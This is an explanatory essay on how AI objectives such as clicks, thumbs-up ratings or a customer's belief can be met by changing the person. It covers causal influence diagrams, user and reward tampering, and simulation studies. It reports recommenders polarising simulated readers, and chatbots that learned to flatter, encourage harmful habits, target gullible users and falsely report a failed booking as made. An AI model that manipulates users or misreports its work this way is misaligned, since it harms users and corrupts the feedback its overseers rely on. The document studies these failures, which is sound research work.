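# Objectives that an AI system can meet by changing the person instead of the world

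## How an objective can be met by changing a person

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity a system is trained to maximize. Some objectives concern only the outside world, such as the energy a building uses or the result of a chess game, while others depend on somebody's mind. A company that wants satisfied customers cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it uses clicks, ratings or survey answers as a score, and these vary with what the customer wants, feels and believes at the time. The *person's state* is the set of preferences, beliefs, moods and opinions that determine how a person responds to or judges what a system does. A system can raise its score by producing something that suits the person's current state or by changing that state. A *path through the person* is a chain of causes from the system's action to its score that passes through the person's state.

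A recommender, the software that picks articles or videos for a user, may be scored on the number of clicks it gets. It can raise that score by finding articles that match the user's present interests or by changing those interests, and a click counts the same either way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same choice for a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. That recommender can improve by predicting better or by shifting its users until they are easier to predict. The shift can occur in the make-up of the audience, when inflammatory material attracts people with extreme views and drives moderate ones away. It can also occur within one person, since exposure to a fake news story makes that story seem more accurate afterwards, and so presumably more interesting.

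An assistant scored by the user's thumbs-up can earn it by solving the user's problem or by leaving the user with a better opinion of the answer than it deserves. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of a summary that sounds credible but misses the key points. An assistant can also influence what the user does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it isolates the mechanism well. The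 ratings rose because the users had changed their behaviour, even though the advice had got worse.

The last case is a booking agent whose score depends on whether the customer believes the booking was made. The agent can produce that belief by making the booking or by falsely reporting that it did. Williams and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and users tend to give bad ratings when the agent mentions the error. After training, the agent sometimes reported a successful booking. At other times it kept requesting details as though nothing had failed, or it questioned the trip itself, asking whether the user wanted to go to New York in that weather. The false report could change what the user believes about the booking, while the question about the weather could change whether the user wants the trip. A real customer would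 discover at the airport that there was no booking, after having already rated the agent.

Feedback is *gameable* when a system can make it more positive in ways that harm or mislead the person who gives it. Williams and colleagues say this can happen because people like validation, rate answers before the long-term effects appear, and do not see everything the system did. Some people may also reward harmful behaviour on purpose. The weakness matters in practice because companies that run chatbots get thumbs-up data for free but have to pay raters.

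### Policy, reward, cause and mediator

A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action a system takes, given what it has observed. A *reward* is a number that the system receives after acting. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that adjust the policy by trial and error so that the rewards add up to more. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out what these terms mean for a news or social media recommender. What the system observes is a record of recent behaviour, for instance the user's clicks in each of several categories over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is the choice of an item, or a bundle of items, to show. The reward is usually a click or a like. A discount factor, written γ, sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones, so that the policy maximises the expected value of

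R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Only the present click matters when γ is zero, but when γ is close to one, a recommendation that brings few clicks now can still be the best choice if it increases later clicks.

This description leaves out the user's mind, but the rewards depend on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so the recommender's records of them are identical. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. If both now receive an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to click. Her interests are a cause of the reward even though no record contains them. Since what people read may change their interests, the recommender's earlier choices can also have helped shape those interests.

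Records alone often can't show whether this is happening. Suppose that people who read provoking articles click more during the following week. The articles may have agitated them, or they may have already been agitated and sought out provoking articles. Both explanations produce the same correlation, but serving more provoking articles raises clicks only if the articles cause the agitation. Telling the two apart requires an *intervention*, which means setting a quantity to a chosen value, leaving every other mechanism alone, and observing what follows. The usual notation, do(X = x), comes from Judea Pearl's work. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains that the operation replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x.

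A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. If an article agitates a reader, and agitation makes the reader click more, agitation is the mediator. Intervening to hold agitation fixed shows how much of the effect it carries, because any effect the article still has on later clicks must come through another route.

### Russell's argument about predictable users

Farquhar and colleagues trace the worry about recommenders to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Platforms typically design content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item they are shown. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that such an algorithm does better by changing users' preferences than by just learning them, because it can make users more predictable and then feed them items that they will probably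 click. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm would push users towards the extremes. Russell presents this as one instance of a general fault in AI, which is that the field builds machines to achieve whatever fixed objective people give them. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 warned about "the purpose put into the machine".

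If clicks depend on preferences and reading affects preferences, then some change in preferences will very likely raise clicks. This doesn't show that making users more predictable will raise clicks, because a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a plausible reason why it could. It may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on, and a recommender that can predict this will choose better items and reach a higher click rate.

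Whether deployed recommenders have learned to do this is an empirical question, and the book claimed far more than its evidence supported when it listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Russell was more careful in his written evidence to a US Senate hearing, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He based the claim about manipulation on theoretical analysis and simulations, and the claim about extreme users on common sense. He also said that researchers cannot run large-scale experiments to test the hypothesis because social media companies are secretive.

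A rival explanation for extreme material in people's feeds is that it may get immediate clicks by appealing to preferences people already have. If so, a recommender that could not change anyone's preferences would show just as much of it. The gain from shifting a person's tastes may also be small compared with the gain from matching their existing ones. Russell's argument is therefore a strong account of what a click objective rewards, but a much weaker account of recent political history.

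### A reader over three rounds

A small example with invented numbers shows how changing a person can raise a system's score. A recommender serves one reader for three rounds and receives one point per click, with no discounting. In each round it offers either a matching article, which fits the reader's interests, or a provoking one. The reader starts out settled. The reader clicks on a matching article with probability 0.5 when settled and 0.8 when agitated. In either state, the reader clicks on a provoking article with probability 0.1, but the article leaves the reader agitated from the next round on. The expected number of clicks is the sum of the probabilities for the three rounds.

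| Articles offered | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, match, match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Provoke, match, match | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Match, provoke, match | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Provoke, provoke, match | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

None of the four schedules that end on a provoking article gets more than 1.1 clicks, so the best schedule is to provoke once at the start and match from then on. Compared with constant matching, this schedule gets 0.4 fewer clicks in the first round and 0.3 more in each of the other two, a net gain of 0.2. A designer measuring total clicks would record a 13 per cent improvement.

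The reader's mood mediates all of the gain, and the matching articles are no better chosen than before. If an intervention keeps the reader settled, the click probability for a matching article goes back to 0.5 in the later rounds. The recommender can find the better schedule without representing moods. It only needs enough trials to detect that an unpopular article at the start goes with more clicks later.

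### Incentive, side effect and intention

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, there is an incentive for any behaviour that could make a learner perform better. The recommender in the example has an incentive to agitate the reader because doing so gains it 0.2 clicks. This incentive exists before any training because it comes from the objective and the reader. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable when its action can change its score by influencing that variable. The paper's example is also a recommender, and the variable is the user's opinions. A causal influence diagram, a graph of what causes what, shows where such incentives can arise.

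A learner can have an incentive without acting on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. A present incentive can stay hidden if the algorithm ignores how its actions affect later users. Changing the training method can then reveal the incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

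Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar division for *user tampering*, in which a recommender influences a user's preferences or opinions because doing so raises its later reward. The incentive makes tampering learnable, but they stress that a system won't necessarily learn it. They compare the system's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, they count the system as exploiting tampering. In the reader example, if recommendations couldn't change preferences, a provoking article would lose 0.4 clicks and gain none later, so a well-trained recommender would never offer one.

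A *side effect* is a change in the person that the system causes but is not rewarded for. Suppose a recommender's only reward is the click in the current round, and it offers an article about a local crime that happens to upset the reader. The reader has changed, perhaps for the worse, but the change did not increase the recommender's reward. Removing the incentive to influence people therefore does not prevent such side effects. Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They consider having no incentive to change them often preferable, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

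Intention is harder to define in a machine. Farquhar and colleagues, following the philosophical work of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, treat a system as influencing something intentionally when it has an incentive to influence that thing and does so. This definition has the advantage of not requiring anyone to find a plan inside the system, so it applies to a lookup table as well as to a language model. But it is broad enough that a recommender that provokes a reader through a random exploratory choice would count as acting intentionally if it had the incentive. The comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans is stricter because it depends on whether the possibility of influence changed what the system learned to do. Intention matters because one common definition of manipulation is influence that is both intentional and covert. Ward and colleagues, who use that definition, consider it unclear whether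 current systems are manipulative.

### Why a better reward is hard to write

One fix is to change the reward so that the system no longer gains by provoking the reader. This is easy in the example because there is only one harmful act, and the designer can name it. If each provoking article loses half a click, constant matching wins by 1.5 to 1.2. A real recommender chooses among millions of items with unknown effects on the people who see them, so the penalty would have to depend on the reader's state, and someone would have to decide which states are bad. Agitation can't be treated as bad in itself, because a reader who gets an accurate flood warning should be agitated.

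Farquhar and colleagues call it an "unenviable task" to write down which user preferences are desirable. They use the term *delicate state* for a part of the environment that is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate influence can easily harm, such as a person's political beliefs. There may be no defensible ranking of political beliefs, and designing a system around one might itself be unethical. Even if a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to describe it correctly.

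Leaving the person's state out of the reward does not remove the incentive to change the person either. A reward of one point per click does not mention preferences, yet it produced the incentive in the first place. Designers could instead train a model of good behaviour on people's feedback. Krueger and colleagues consider this a promising way to specify what designers want, but they point out that a system can also perform well on human feedback by altering people's preferences so that they become easier to satisfy.

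Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal paths. This lets a designer deny the system credit for changing a person's preferences without having to rank those preferences, but the designer has to know which causal paths pass through the person.

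## Drawing the causal diagram and finding the paths through the person

A designer can look for paths through the person before training a system. The designer first lists every decision the system makes, every quantity that counts towards its score, and the person's state at each time it could matter. The designer then draws an arrow from one item to another wherever a change in the first could directly change the second, and follows the arrows forward from each decision. If a path from a decision to the score passes through the person's state, the system may be able to raise its score by influencing the person. If there is no such path, and the diagram is correct, influencing the person cannot raise the score.

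### The graph and the numbers behind it

*Agent Incentives* formalizes this procedure with a *causal influence diagram*, a directed acyclic graph in which every arrow has a direction and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Squares are decisions, diamonds are the quantities that make up the system's score, and circles are everything else, including the person's state. No arrows leave a diamond. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means causal influence, while an arrow into a square marks information available to the system when it makes that decision. Because the graph can't contain loops, anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment. For example, a reader's mood may affect a click, which affects the choice of the next article and then the mood again, so the diagram has one mood node for each round.

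The graph shows which nodes may affect which others, but not by how much. A *structural causal influence model* adds the quantities. It gives each node an independent random input with a specified probability distribution. It also gives each node other than the decisions a function that computes the node's value from its random input and the nodes with arrows into it. Once a policy supplies the functions for the decisions, the designer can calculate the expected score, with or without an intervention. In the three-round reader example, the graph has an arrow from mood to click, and the model adds the click probabilities for each mood.

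The instrumental control incentive can now have its formal definition. Let U be the total score, X a variable such as the reader's mood, and c whatever the system has observed. Write X(d) for the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d, and U(X(d)) for the score if X took that value while the actual decision kept all its other effects. The system has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

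E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

Suppose the recommender chooses only the first article, and matching articles follow in both later rounds. The best choice is the provoking article, with 1.7 expected clicks. Now suppose the reader sees that article but ends up in the settled mood that a matching article would have left. The expected clicks fall to 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1. Because the totals differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the mood. The gap of 0.6 is the part of the score that depends on changing the reader. It is larger than the net gain of 0.2 because it leaves out the clicks lost in the first round.

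In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formula by splitting the decision into two copies, one that acts only through X and one that acts on everything else. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the score. Because the definition covers only one decision, they also discuss how to handle a system that makes many. An analyst can hold the other decisions to fixed policies, as in the calculation above, or treat the whole policy as a single decision. Fixing the other decisions is unrealistic if they would adapt, and treating the policy as one decision hides which decision the incentive belongs to.

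The definition of an instrumental control incentive identifies a variable but not the direction in which the system would push it. If agitated readers clicked on matching articles with probability 0.2, the best policy would be to keep the reader settled, which would yield 1.5 clicks. Giving the reader an agitated mood would cut that to 0.9, so the recommender would still have an instrumental control incentive over the mood, even though its best policy doesn't change it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intending to influence a variable from intending to cause a particular outcome, and designers usually want to know about the outcome.

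The system must also be able to affect the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticises an earlier definition under which a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a similar example in which the best possible outcome for an algorithm is that the user falls asleep. The algorithm does not intend this outcome because it can't influence it.

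### What a path can and cannot establish

A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and if none leads from X to the score, changing X doesn't change the score. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is a path through X, one can always choose functions that carry a change in the decision along it to the score.

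A graph "admits" an incentive if some model with that graph has the incentive, though the real one may not. An arrow from mood to click means only that mood may affect clicking, so the same graph also fits a reader who clicks half the time in any mood. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present.

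A recommender can have an instrumental control incentive over the reader's mood and still get fewer clicks by acting on it. If agitation raised the click probability to 0.65 instead of 0.8, provoking the reader would gain 0.3 clicks in the later rounds and lose 0.4 in the first, so the recommender would do best by matching every time. Provoking the reader increases total clicks only when the agitated click probability is above 0.7, and a causal diagram cannot show whether that is true of real readers.

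### The opinions missing from the recommender's records

Reinforcement learning papers usually describe a recommender in terms of its records of user behaviour, its recommendations and its rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the diagram that follows from this description and call it naive. The record at time t, Sₜ, informs the recommendation Aₜ, and together they determine the next record, Sₜ₊₁. The reward Rₜ comes from comparing Sₜ with Sₜ₊₁, which shows whether the user clicked. In this diagram, every path from a recommendation to a reward runs only through the records. Designers want the system to influence these records, because a good record is one in which the user liked many recent recommendations.

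Alice and Bob, the two students with identical click records but different reasons for clicking, are a counterexample to the naive diagram. In that diagram, only the record and the recommendation affect the next record, so both students should be equally likely to click on the next article. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node θₜ, with an arrow into the next record, for the interests that the user's recorded behaviour does not capture.

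They also draw an arrow from the recommendation Aₜ to the later interests θₜ₊₁. Alice and Bob can't justify this one, since two people can differ in their interests without any recommender having caused the difference. It rests on the separate claim that what people read can change what interests them. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not model how this happens, and the arrow asserts only that it may. With both arrows in place, the diagram contains the path

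Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁.

A recommendation changes the user's interests, which affect whether the user clicks on the next recommendation, and that click earns a reward. Longer paths pass through the interests at several times, so the reward can come many recommendations later. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that any practical redesign of the records could easily remove the link from interests to clicks. They also consider a recommender whose reward includes the time a user spends on an article, though its records omit that time. The diagram for that recommender needs another hidden node, for whatever makes users respond differently to the same article, but it still contains the original path.

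Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as *learnable* for a recommendation algorithm if and only if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some time. Such a goal requires that the algorithm can affect those interests and that doing so increases its expected reward. The diagram shows only whether a causal path exists. Their simulation shows that a recommender can gain by polarising its users. They also conclude that learnable tampering is present almost uniformly among leading systems of this kind, but their diagram does not support so strong a claim. It shows that tampering could increase the algorithm's reward on a real platform. Whether it does depends on how much real users change and how much more they then click.

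### Changing the user or changing the reward function

When a recommender changes a user's interests, it changes the chance that a given article leads to a click, but its reward function still gives one point for each click. In reinforcement learning, the chance of a click belongs to the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore class user tampering as tampering with the transition function rather than the reward function.

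Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-function tampering with a grid in which an agent is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two tiles set the rewards for diamonds and rocks, and the agent can switch either reward between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. The rewards start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and visiting the user's tile corrects them. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both rewards to +1, which changes what rocks and diamonds are worth but not how they move, and then collects everything.

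The grid also has a correct answer that the agent cannot affect, because the user wants diamonds throughout, whatever the tiles show. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the interests of a recommender system's user are not fixed in this way, because the recommendations alter the interests that the system is supposed to serve.

This matters for the choice of remedy. Everitt and colleagues analyse several agents that have no incentive to corrupt the reward function, and Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three of the designs fail to carry over to users:

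- An agent can judge future events by its current reward function while planning for the possibility that its later decisions will follow a different one. In the grid it avoids the user so that nobody corrects it, and it goes on gathering rocks.
- It can treat what the user says or does purely as evidence about a fixed intended reward.
- It can use the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some safe policy from the start.

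All three analyses assume that the hidden reward settings do not affect what happens next in the environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *uninformativity*. The assumption fails for a user's interests because they help determine the next click. A designer could restore it by deleting all traces of past success from the records, but the recommender could no longer learn which recommendations work.

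In the remaining design, the agent evaluates future events with its current reward function and ignores the fact that this function may change. This design does not need uninformativity, and Kasirzadeh and Evans think it could in principle carry over, with the score coming from a model of the user's present preferences instead of the user's actual clicks. They see unsolved problems in learning such a model and keeping it up to date. The original analysis also assumes that the reward function is private to the agent and so can't directly affect the rest of the world, which Farquhar and colleagues note is a common assumption in work on reward tampering. But people act on their opinions, so the remedy is safe only if the score excludes everything a user does as a result of an opinion that the system has changed.

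### Feedback as part of the reward process

Other researchers count the person as part of the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues say this reward process typically includes the reward function, the mechanism that supplies it with information, and sometimes a way for the user to update it. On this view, social media algorithms are already tampering with their reward process if their task is to serve useful content and they really do influence users' emotions to get more likes. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent manipulating a human into giving it more positive feedback. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists influencing the users who train a reward model as a form of reward tampering, alongside rewriting the reward function's code and manipulating its inputs.

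Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, argue that any feedback mechanism is open to influence by the system that learns from it. They describe a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. In their model, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to their idealised preferences before any manipulation. The assistant never observes this reward directly, but receives a report that the user's state of mind may have corrupted.

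The disagreement is mostly about where to draw the edge of the reward function, and the arrows are much the same either way. Everitt and colleagues themselves say that reward-function tampering depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function. It is more useful to look at what the system does with the person's response. If it only counts clicks, the counting rule stays fixed and Kasirzadeh and Evans's account fits better. If a company uses the ratings to train a reward model, a user whose standards have shifted will change the rule that scores later answers, including answers to other people. This case is much closer to the switched tiles in the grid.

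### Diagrams for clicks, ratings and beliefs

The table lists the main paths for three of the objectives discussed so far. Each path starts at a decision and ends at the score.

| Objective | Path | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks over three rounds | article 1 → click 1 | The reader clicks because the article suits them |
| | article 1 → mood 2 → click 2 | The reader is agitated and clicks more in the next round |
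| | article 1 → mood 2 → mood 3 → click 3 | The agitation lasts into the final round |
| Thumbs-up | answer → problem solved → opinion of answer → rating | The user tries the answer and it works |
| | answer → opinion of answer → rating | The answer sounds better than it is |
| | answer → user's behaviour → mood → rating | The user follows bad advice and enjoys it |
| Belief that the booking exists | booking attempt → booking → confirmation → belief | The airline's email convinces the customer |
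| | message → belief | The agent reports a booking, truly or falsely |

For clicks, the designer can separate the good path from the bad ones by checking which go through the reader's mood. This check doesn't work for a thumbs-up, because every path to a rating runs through the user, including the one on which the assistant solves the problem. The diagram of even a well-designed rating scheme will therefore show a possible incentive to influence the user's opinion. The designer has to look one arrow further back, at what changed that opinion. The scheme is meant to reward the assistant when the opinion improved because the answer worked, not because it was worded confidently.

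The belief objective can leave the agent with no incentive to do the task. In the test with the faulty booking tool, the user could not see the tool's output and there was no airline email, so the path through the confirmation disappears. The agent decides whether to attempt the booking and what to tell the user. The result of the attempt can affect the user's belief only by informing the agent's message. Everitt and colleagues show that when every path from a node to the score passes through the agent's own actions, the only instrumental reason to influence that node is to make it more informative about something else. Here the agent has nothing else to find out. If it is free to report success whatever the result, the diagram rules out an incentive to make the booking, which is the incentive the designer wanted.

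Asking for the rating after the customer has checked in would restore the missing path, because the customer's beliefs would then depend on whether the booking exists.

The false report resembles what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the reward function's input. In another version of their grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, and a reward function that relies on the same view gives it reward for them. The customer's belief corresponds to that view. The question about the weather in New York needs a separate node for whether the customer still wants the trip.

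### What an omitted arrow hides

A diagram can only rule incentives out, and it does so through its missing arrows, so the dangerous mistake is to leave out an arrow that belongs there. Suppose the designer of the three-round recommender assumes that articles don't affect moods and deletes the arrow from article 1 to mood 2. No path now runs from the decision through the mood, so the diagram rules out any incentive to agitate the reader. But a recommender trained on the real reader would still gain its 0.2 clicks by provoking them.

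Leaving out the mood node can make the gain look harmless. In the click logs, an unusually successful round follows a record that contains a provoking article. A designer who thinks the record caused that success will attribute the gain to a path from one record to the next, and Kasirzadeh and Evans treat that kind of path as intended and safe.

A diagram can omit a path because its time steps are too coarse. In the reader example, a provoking article changes the reader's mood only from the next round on, so a diagram with one mood per round, fixed before the article appears, is correct. But a real headline can agitate someone in the second before they decide whether to click. To show that path, the designer would need to include one mood before the headline and another after it in each round.

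Assumptions about the rest of the system can have the same effect. Everitt and colleagues say that the assumptions behind their own remedies would be easy to miss without a careful diagram, and that in hindsight these assumptions correspond to real failures. For example, if others can see an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by changing that function to convince them that it will cooperate. The single-decision test can also miss the effects of another learning component. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common training method in which one component, the critic, learns to predict the real reward and scores another, the actor. No path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to the critic's score, yet the actor behaves as if it had an incentive to control that state.

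An unnecessary arrow does less harm than a missing one, because it can only produce a false alarm. But a designer who draws every conceivable arrow will find a path through the person everywhere and learn nothing. The designer should therefore have a reason for each arrow left out, such as the order of events, a physical barrier like the hidden tool output, or an experiment in which changing one variable did not change the other. Logs alone are not enough, and Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and others that incentives cannot be inferred without assumptions about causes.

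### Choosing the variables

Nobody can observe a person's state directly, and there is no agreed list of its parts. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless when the question is only whether some path exists, but it causes trouble when the designer wants to allow some effects and not others. An accurate article about a flood may give a reader a true belief and also frighten them. If the diagram has one node for the reader's whole state of mind, both effects follow the same path, and the designer can't permit one without the other. Farquhar and colleagues split the state into delicate and robust parts and give each its own nodes, but the analyst has to decide which parts are which. Splitting the state further makes the diagram more precise, but it also adds arrows that need justifying and quantities that nobody has measured.

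The boundary of the person's state is also unclear. A habit of opening the app at breakfast is partly a preference and partly the user's morning routine, and a click record is part of the outside world but also carries information about the person. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the designer must include the user's mental state and information sources, and separate what the user reports from what they would have preferred before any manipulation. There may be no record of those earlier preferences for someone who has used the same recommender for ten years.

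## Testing in simulation whether a system learns to change its users

A causal diagram cannot show whether a system will learn to use a path through the person. We can test this with Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering, which is met if the learned policy, π, differs in any state from π′, the policy that the same training would produce if recommendations could not affect preferences.

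Nobody can train π′ on real users, because there is no way to stop what people read from affecting what they want. In a simulation, the programmer can delete the rule that links recommendations to preferences, train again and compare the results.

Training involves chance, so two systems trained in the same world can recommend different things in a state that rarely occurs, and a difference in one state is enough to meet the definition. A tester should therefore train several copies in each world and check that recommendations differ more between the two worlds than between copies trained in the same world.

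Like an instrumental control incentive, a difference between the policies does not show in which direction the system influences its users. A recommender also counts as exploiting tampering if it avoids a popular headline only because the headline would annoy the reader for the rest of the week, so the tester still has to look at what the system does.

### A recommender that polarised its simulated readers

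Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation of political news. In each episode, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives one point per click. Its records contain only the number of recommendations and clicks for each source. Each user has a hidden probability of clicking on each source. The initial probabilities are as follows:

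| Simulated user | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One rule lets the recommender change these numbers. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. The probability cannot go above 0.75. No recommendation changes the centrist user. The rule simplifies findings by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more polarised.

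The recommender used *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and updates the estimates as rewards come in. Industrial recommenders mostly use a version with neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version because it provably converges towards the best policy, while the neural version might settle on a good policy that doesn't tamper. Their experiment shows what the best policy looks like in this small world, but not how easily an industrial system would find it.

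After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. The policy for left-wing users had three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the episode, the recommender offered mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses showed what kind of user it was dealing with.
- In the second quarter it offered mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on.
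- In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often.

Right-wing users got the same treatment with left and right reversed, while the centrist user got articles that matched their initial preferences. The three phases also appeared with users who were not part of the training, including one who initially clicked on half of all left-wing articles and 5 per cent of the others.

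Kasirzadeh and Evans infer from this pattern that the recommender exploits tampering. They compared it with a random recommender and a simple baseline, but not with a policy trained with the polarising rule switched off. The centrist user partly makes up for the missing comparison, because the recommender cannot change that user's preferences and doesn't try to. Even without the polarising rule, a few right-wing articles at the start would help the recommender identify the user, but it would have no reason to offer so many after that.

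The programmers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is no evidence that opposing articles polarise real people. It is more informative to ask how strong the effect has to be before tampering pays. Take the strong left user, and suppose the recommender already knows their views. Opening with a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one costs 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks. If that article multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by p, each of the 29 left-wing articles that follow gains 0.4(p − 1) clicks. Ignoring the study's very slight discounting of later rewards, the right-wing article pays if

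29 × 0.4 × (p − 1) > 0.3,

which means p must be greater than about 1.026. A rise in the click probability from 40 to just over 41 per cent is enough, provided it lasts. In the simulation it always does, whereas a real reader might get over one annoying article by the afternoon.

The baseline recommends at random for the first ten rounds and then sticks to whichever source has had the highest click rate. It did about as well as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. But the baseline also gains from polarisation, though only by accident. Ten random recommendations to a left-wing user include three right-wing articles on average, and each of them raises later clicks. The similar results therefore don't show that tampering adds little in this world. Measuring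 how many clicks it adds would require training π′ without the polarising rule and then running it in the world that has the rule.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues ran a much larger test with language models. Besides the booking and advice tasks described earlier, they used *therapy-talk*, in which a user discusses a problem such as gambling or theft with a therapy chatbot, and *political-questions*, in which the user's question reveals their opinion. They divided the four kinds of task into 28 sub-environments, twelve of them in therapy-talk, and had a language model write about 130,000 opening situations.

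The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. After it held a batch of 160 conversations, a second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, and the updated chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers chose this indirect scheme because language models were very bad at imitating users who only occasionally press a button.

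Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate users. Before training, it behaved well except in some of its advice on harmful actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In therapy-talk, the chatbot learned to encourage violence, drug use or theft when the user wanted encouragement. In political-questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

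In these runs every user gave gameable feedback. That is unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would rate an uncomfortable truth above approval of a habit they want to quit, so the researchers mixed two kinds of users. The chatbot's notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately. It could do this because the notes let it tell the groups apart and earn high ratings from both.

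The chatbot could learn to target gameable users even when the notes did not describe them as gullible. In one follow-up, half of the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another follow-up, the opening messages and notes were identical, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only by talking to them. With such poor clues, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and also in 20 per cent of conversations with the others, whose feedback never rewarded the harm.

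### Changed preferences, changed choices and false beliefs

Williams and colleagues call what they found *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. Their tasks involve several effects on the simulated user.

| Learned behaviour | How it raises the rating |
|---|---|
| Encouraging a harmful habit | The user already wants approval, so nothing about their wishes has to change |
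| Agreeing with a political opinion | The user already holds the opinion |
| Leaving out the drawbacks of a risky action | The user chooses the action and enjoys it |
| Reporting a booking that failed | The user falsely believes the booking exists |
| Questioning the trip after a failed booking | The user may give up the plan, and the chatbot avoids mentioning the error |

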